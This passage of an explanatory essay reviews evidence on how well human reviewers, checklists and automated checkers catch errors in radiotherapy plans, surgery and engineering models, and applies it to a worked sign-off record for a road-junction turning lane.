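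The software's plans met every dose target for the smaller volume. For the correct volume, the dose reaching at least 98% of the prostate target fell from a median of 59.0 gray to 56.2, below the required 57.

Two of the five physicists never commented on margins, so they missed all four margin errors. The other three caught all four but also flagged 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 plans with correct margins. A physicist who rejected every plan would also have caught every error, so a catch rate means little without the number of false alarms.

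The researchers put "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" in the target's name for half of the plans, but this didn't help the reviewers, who may not have expected to find the information there. Measuring the margin was hard because it is three-dimensional, and recreating it in a second program gave slightly different shapes.

The physicists did better at checking the prescribed dose, and none of them flagged a correct dose as wrong. Four of the five noticed the wrong dose in the first half of the plans and three did in the second, so the paper's overall figure of 80% seems a little high.

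This was a small experiment at one institution, but the remedies that Court and colleagues rank highest don't depend on the review. They want the software to fill in each clinic's standard margins and warn anyone who changes them. A crash model could similarly flag a weekday traffic count when someone enters it, instead of leaving a reviewer to spot it weeks later.

### What a checklist adds

Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, tested a checklist written for automatically generated plans. Eight physicists caught 27 of 40 planted errors (68%) without it. Two weeks later, they used the checklist on new plans and caught 35 of 40 (88%). Practice may explain some of the gain, because the physicists had already reviewed ten such plans.

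The checklist had 90 items, and 80% of the physicists said it was too long. The researchers cut it to 18, keeping the items on failures specific to automated planning. Six trainees with the shorter list caught 70% of the errors, while eight without it caught 53%. With so few people, that difference could be due to chance.

The checklist helped most with errors that physicists tended to overlook. Their catch rate for doses scaled too high or too low rose from 25% to 75%. But it couldn't replace experience. Among those using the checklist, all the physicists noticed when the treated area didn't match the prescription, but only one of the six trainees did.

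### Letting software check first

*Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* (Semeniuk and Wroe, 2026) describes a program that checks over 50 settings in about ten seconds. The program found errors in 48.6% of 463 plans awaiting review and in 37.1% of 159 plans that physicists had already approved.

The two groups contained different plans, so comparing them doesn't show that the physicists fixed only about a quarter of the faulty ones. Most of the errors were also minor, such as scheduling the wrong type of X-ray image. The totals depended on which errors the program checked for. When the researchers added a check on imaging, the share of plans with errors rose from about 25% to 55%.

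Checking programs reduce the errors they target. *Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation* reports that after one clinic introduced a checker, 67% fewer errors in the reference dose reached the physicists. The physicists still found about four errors a day, as before, perhaps because they had more time to look for other problems. Prescription errors remained common because staff still copied prescription figures by hand.

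Dewhurst, Lowe and colleagues (2015), in *AutoLock*, blocked each radiotherapy plan until it passed every automated check and the planner confirmed every checklist item. Reviewers then rejected about a third fewer plans. Cleveland Clinic's *Automated screening reduces errors in radiation treatment planning* reports that errors fell by 24.1% in the year after screening began and by 59.1% the next year, a combined fall of 69%. Other changes at the clinics could have contributed to both results.

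A newer approach is to flag plans that break no rule but look unusual. *Evaluation of an interpretable deep-learning model for the automated plan review* describes a clinic where a trained model does this and senior physicists verify the plans by hand. A road authority could use this approach to decide which of its 600 junctions to visit.

Simple comparisons could also help on building projects. ICE describes an eight-storey building whose drawings, generated from a building information model, left out several columns. Nobody noticed the error before it reached construction. If the structural analysis included those columns, a program could have compared it with the drawings and found the missing columns in seconds.

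### Why surgical checklists worked in some places

The best-known checklist is the World Health Organization's list for surgery, which has 19 items that the team goes through aloud at three points in an operation. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) reports that after eight hospitals around the world introduced it, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. But the study had no comparison group, so other changes may have helped.

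*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, describes a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals. Groups of staff started using the checklist at different times, in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison. Patient Safety Solutions' *The Great Checklist Debate* (2015) reports that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% and deaths from 1.6% to 1.0%, though the drop in deaths could have been chance.

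A much larger study had already found no statistically significant change in deaths or complications after hospitals adopted a surgical checklist. From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to publish how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared over 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%.

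The checklist may still have had a modest benefit in Ontario. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which rules out the near-halving reported in 2009 but not a smaller reduction.

The most likely explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. Yet according to Urbach and colleagues, teams at a Dutch hospital where the checklist was also mandatory fully completed it in 39% of operations. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, found that teams started the checklist over 90% of the time but carried out its final stage less than half the time.

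Urbach and colleagues also note that Ontario didn't require team training, which accompanied the checklist in several of the successful studies. But 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort, so a complete lack of preparation can't explain Ontario's result. Ontario also had less to gain. About 60% of its operations were day cases, and its recorded complication rate was about a third of the 2009 study's, partly because the two studies counted complications differently.

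A construction firm could complete every form and still do very little checking. Even a worker who ticks a box honestly can miss the problem. ICE describes two mobile phone towers that fell from a roof after a storm because their epoxy anchors had come loose. The air temperature was within the limit when workers installed the anchors, so they could truthfully have ticked a line reading "air temperature within limit", but the anchors had been lying in the sun on a hot roof.

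### What carries over to a physical site

The percentages probably don't carry over to construction. A physicist can compare a plan with a written prescription and with hundreds of similar plans, while an engineer may have only an old survey of an unusual site. Patients also usually receive their radiation over many sessions, which gives staff later chances to notice an error, whereas a contractor pours a foundation once.

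The pattern of errors is more likely to carry over to site reviewers, who should also do well when they can compare two figures and badly when the whole design rests on a wrong input or leaves something out. To catch those errors, they need an independent reference, such as a new traffic count or a column list from another source.

### The arithmetic of a second checker

Suppose two engineers each catch 60% of the errors in a design. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so together they catch 84%. If the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is

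0.4² + r × 0.4 × 0.6

| Correlation between misses | Caught by at least one | Gain from the second engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 24 points |
| 0.25 | 78% | 18 points |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12 points |
| 0.75 | 66% | 6 points |
| 1 | 60% | None |

If a second engineer reruns the first engineer's computer model with the same inputs, the check is close to the case in the bottom row. The second signature adds almost no protection, though it makes the file look safer.

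Engineers who never speak to each other may still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose half the errors are easy and each engineer catches 90% of those, while the other half are hard and each catches 30%. Each engineer still catches 60% overall. Together, two engineers catch 99% of the easy errors and 51% of the hard ones, or 75% of all errors. A third engineer would raise this to only 83%.

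Giving the second engineer a different job would work better. If that engineer visits the site and catches 90% of the hard errors but only 30% of the easy ones, the pair catches 93% of all errors. For the turning lane, the second engineer should therefore start from the raw traffic count and the junction, and look at the tool's output last.

Ford, Terezakis and colleagues, in *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, found a similar benefit from combining different checks. For 292 potentially severe radiotherapy incidents and some minor ones, they worked out which of 15 common checks could have detected each. The physicist's review could have detected 63%, and no other check reached half. Seven checks together could have detected 97%, and adding more brought no improvement. These figures assume that staff do the checks perfectly. Practice can fall far short of that, as shown by the 38% that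 Gopan and colleagues found in their 2016 study of real incidents.

A second checker also adds false alarms. If two engineers each wrongly object to 10% of sound designs and their mistakes are unrelated, 19% of sound designs will get at least one objection. Someone has to resolve these objections, and if most turn out to be wrong, people may start ignoring them.

### An eight-item checklist for underground models

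*Machine learning cannot decarbonise the subsurface until it can be audited* (Menke, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a checklist for models that inform decisions about geothermal energy and the underground storage of carbon dioxide or hydrogen. Mistakes in these decisions can be serious. In 2017, a geothermal project at Pohang in South Korea triggered a magnitude 5.5 earthquake by injecting fluid into the rock.

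Most of the eight items also make sense for a crash model.

| Item | What it could reveal at the junction |
|---|---|
| Name the quantity that the decision depends on | The authority needs crashes prevented, not total crashes |
| Describe the uncertainty | The lane may prevent 1.1 or 1.6 crashes a year |
| Declare the physical constraints | Little, since crashes obey no conservation law |
| State the range of validity | The model doesn't cover a supermarket entrance so close |
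| Report stress tests | The result depends heavily on the lane's assumed effect |
| Keep an audit trail | The side-road traffic count dates from 2023 |
| Define who can override the model and what happens then | Nobody has decided who may postpone the lane |
| Document the link to action | A high ranking doesn't by itself justify building |

The list is short enough to use, and its items on validity and the audit trail deal with wrong inputs, which reviewers in the radiotherapy experiments often missed. But Menke and colleagues haven't tested how many errors the list catches. It also has no item for a site visit, legal limits or effects on other people. That is understandable in a list for assessing models, but the list leaves out much of what the road authority needs to know.

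A larger problem is that most of the items only require someone to state or document something. A complete audit trail for one of Court and colleagues' faulty plans would have accurately recorded a margin of 3 millimetres, and the plan would still have been faulty. Ontario's hospitals showed how little a reported yes can mean, and people can easily answer yes to an item like "uncertainty characterised".

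Elsewhere in the paper, Menke and colleagues give the example of a model whose 90% ranges contain only 60% of the pressure readings held back for testing. They say the operator should recalibrate such a model before using it, and a reviewer can check for both percentages. The paper also proposes a useful record for each model update, in which the accountable engineer signs, explains the reasoning from risk to action, and justifies any override.

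### A sign-off record for the junction

A sign-off record for the turning lane should ask for values, dates and names, so that nobody can complete it just by ticking boxes. It should also fit on one page. Longer documents, such as the override log or a surveyor's written reliability decision, can go in the file behind it.

The authority first has to work out what its decision depends on. With a concrete slab over the gas main, the lane would cost £680,000 and have to prevent 1.36 injury crashes a year to be worth building. It would prevent 1.64 if the usual factor of 0.69 applies, or 1.06 if the supermarket entrance raises the factor to 0.80. If those are the only two possibilities, the lane is worth building when the chance that the usual factor applies is above

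(1.36 − 1.06) / (1.64 − 1.06) ≈ 52%

Nobody at the authority knows whether the chance is above or below that, but crash records from junctions that already have both a lane and an entrance could show which by June. Waiting for the records need not delay the lane, because buying the strip of garden takes nine months anyway. Meanwhile, the authority can negotiate an option, so that it pays for the land only if it decides to build. The purchase and ten weeks of construction would take just over 11 months, so the work could still meet a 12-month grant deadline if negotiations start now.

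| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Output and version | Planning tool 3.1, run on 23 November 2026: build the lane, and injury crashes will fall from 5.3 to 3.7 a year |
| Assumptions checked | Side-road traffic: 5,400 vehicles a day, from a new count. Main-road traffic: 14,000, accepted from the 2023 count. Lane factor of 0.69: no evidence for a junction with an entrance nearby |
| Site evidence | Visit on Saturday 14 November 2026: the entrance is 40 metres away, and drivers leaving it would cut across the lane. Gas main: 0.75 metres deep according to the records, but nobody has exposed it |
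| Legal limits | The owner hasn't agreed to sell 1.5 metres of garden. The gas company hasn't answered about the slab |
| Effects | About 150 more vehicles pass the school in the half hour before lessons. People on foot spend three more seconds in the road |
| Doubts | The lane may prevent only 1.1 crashes a year, when it needs to prevent 1.4 |
| Second check | Owen Tate recalculated the traffic from the raw count and visited separately, before seeing the tool's output. Nobody has checked drainage |
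| Decision | Do not build yet. Decide again by 30 June 2027 |
| Conditions | By 31 March: dig trial holes, get the gas company's written answer, and try longer green lights for four weeks while counting vehicles at the school. By 30 June: agree the land option and collect the crash records |
| Decision-maker | Helen Pryce, chief engineer, 4 December 2026 |
| What would reopen it early | The gas company refuses the slab, the supermarket moves its entrance, or the crash records arrive |

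Pryce can also write down in advance how she will use the crash records. The lane has to prevent 1.36 of the 5.3 crashes, so the factor must be no higher than about 0.74. If the records from similar junctions show a lower factor, the lane is worth building, provided the owner and the gas company agree and the authority can protect the children walking to school. If the factor is higher, she should reject the lane. If the estimate is close to 0.74, she will have to use her judgement, and she should record that too.

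If the gas company refused, Pryce could reject the lane without waiting for the records, because moving the main would cost too much and take too long for the grant. Pryce could then look at cheaper ways to make the junction safer.

Tate should keep the list of deadlines, because Pryce has 599 other junctions to think about. At the present rate, about three injury crashes will happen at this one before the end of June. The lane couldn't have opened in time to prevent them, but changing the signals or the supermarket entrance might prevent them, so the authority shouldn't leave the junction as it is while it waits.
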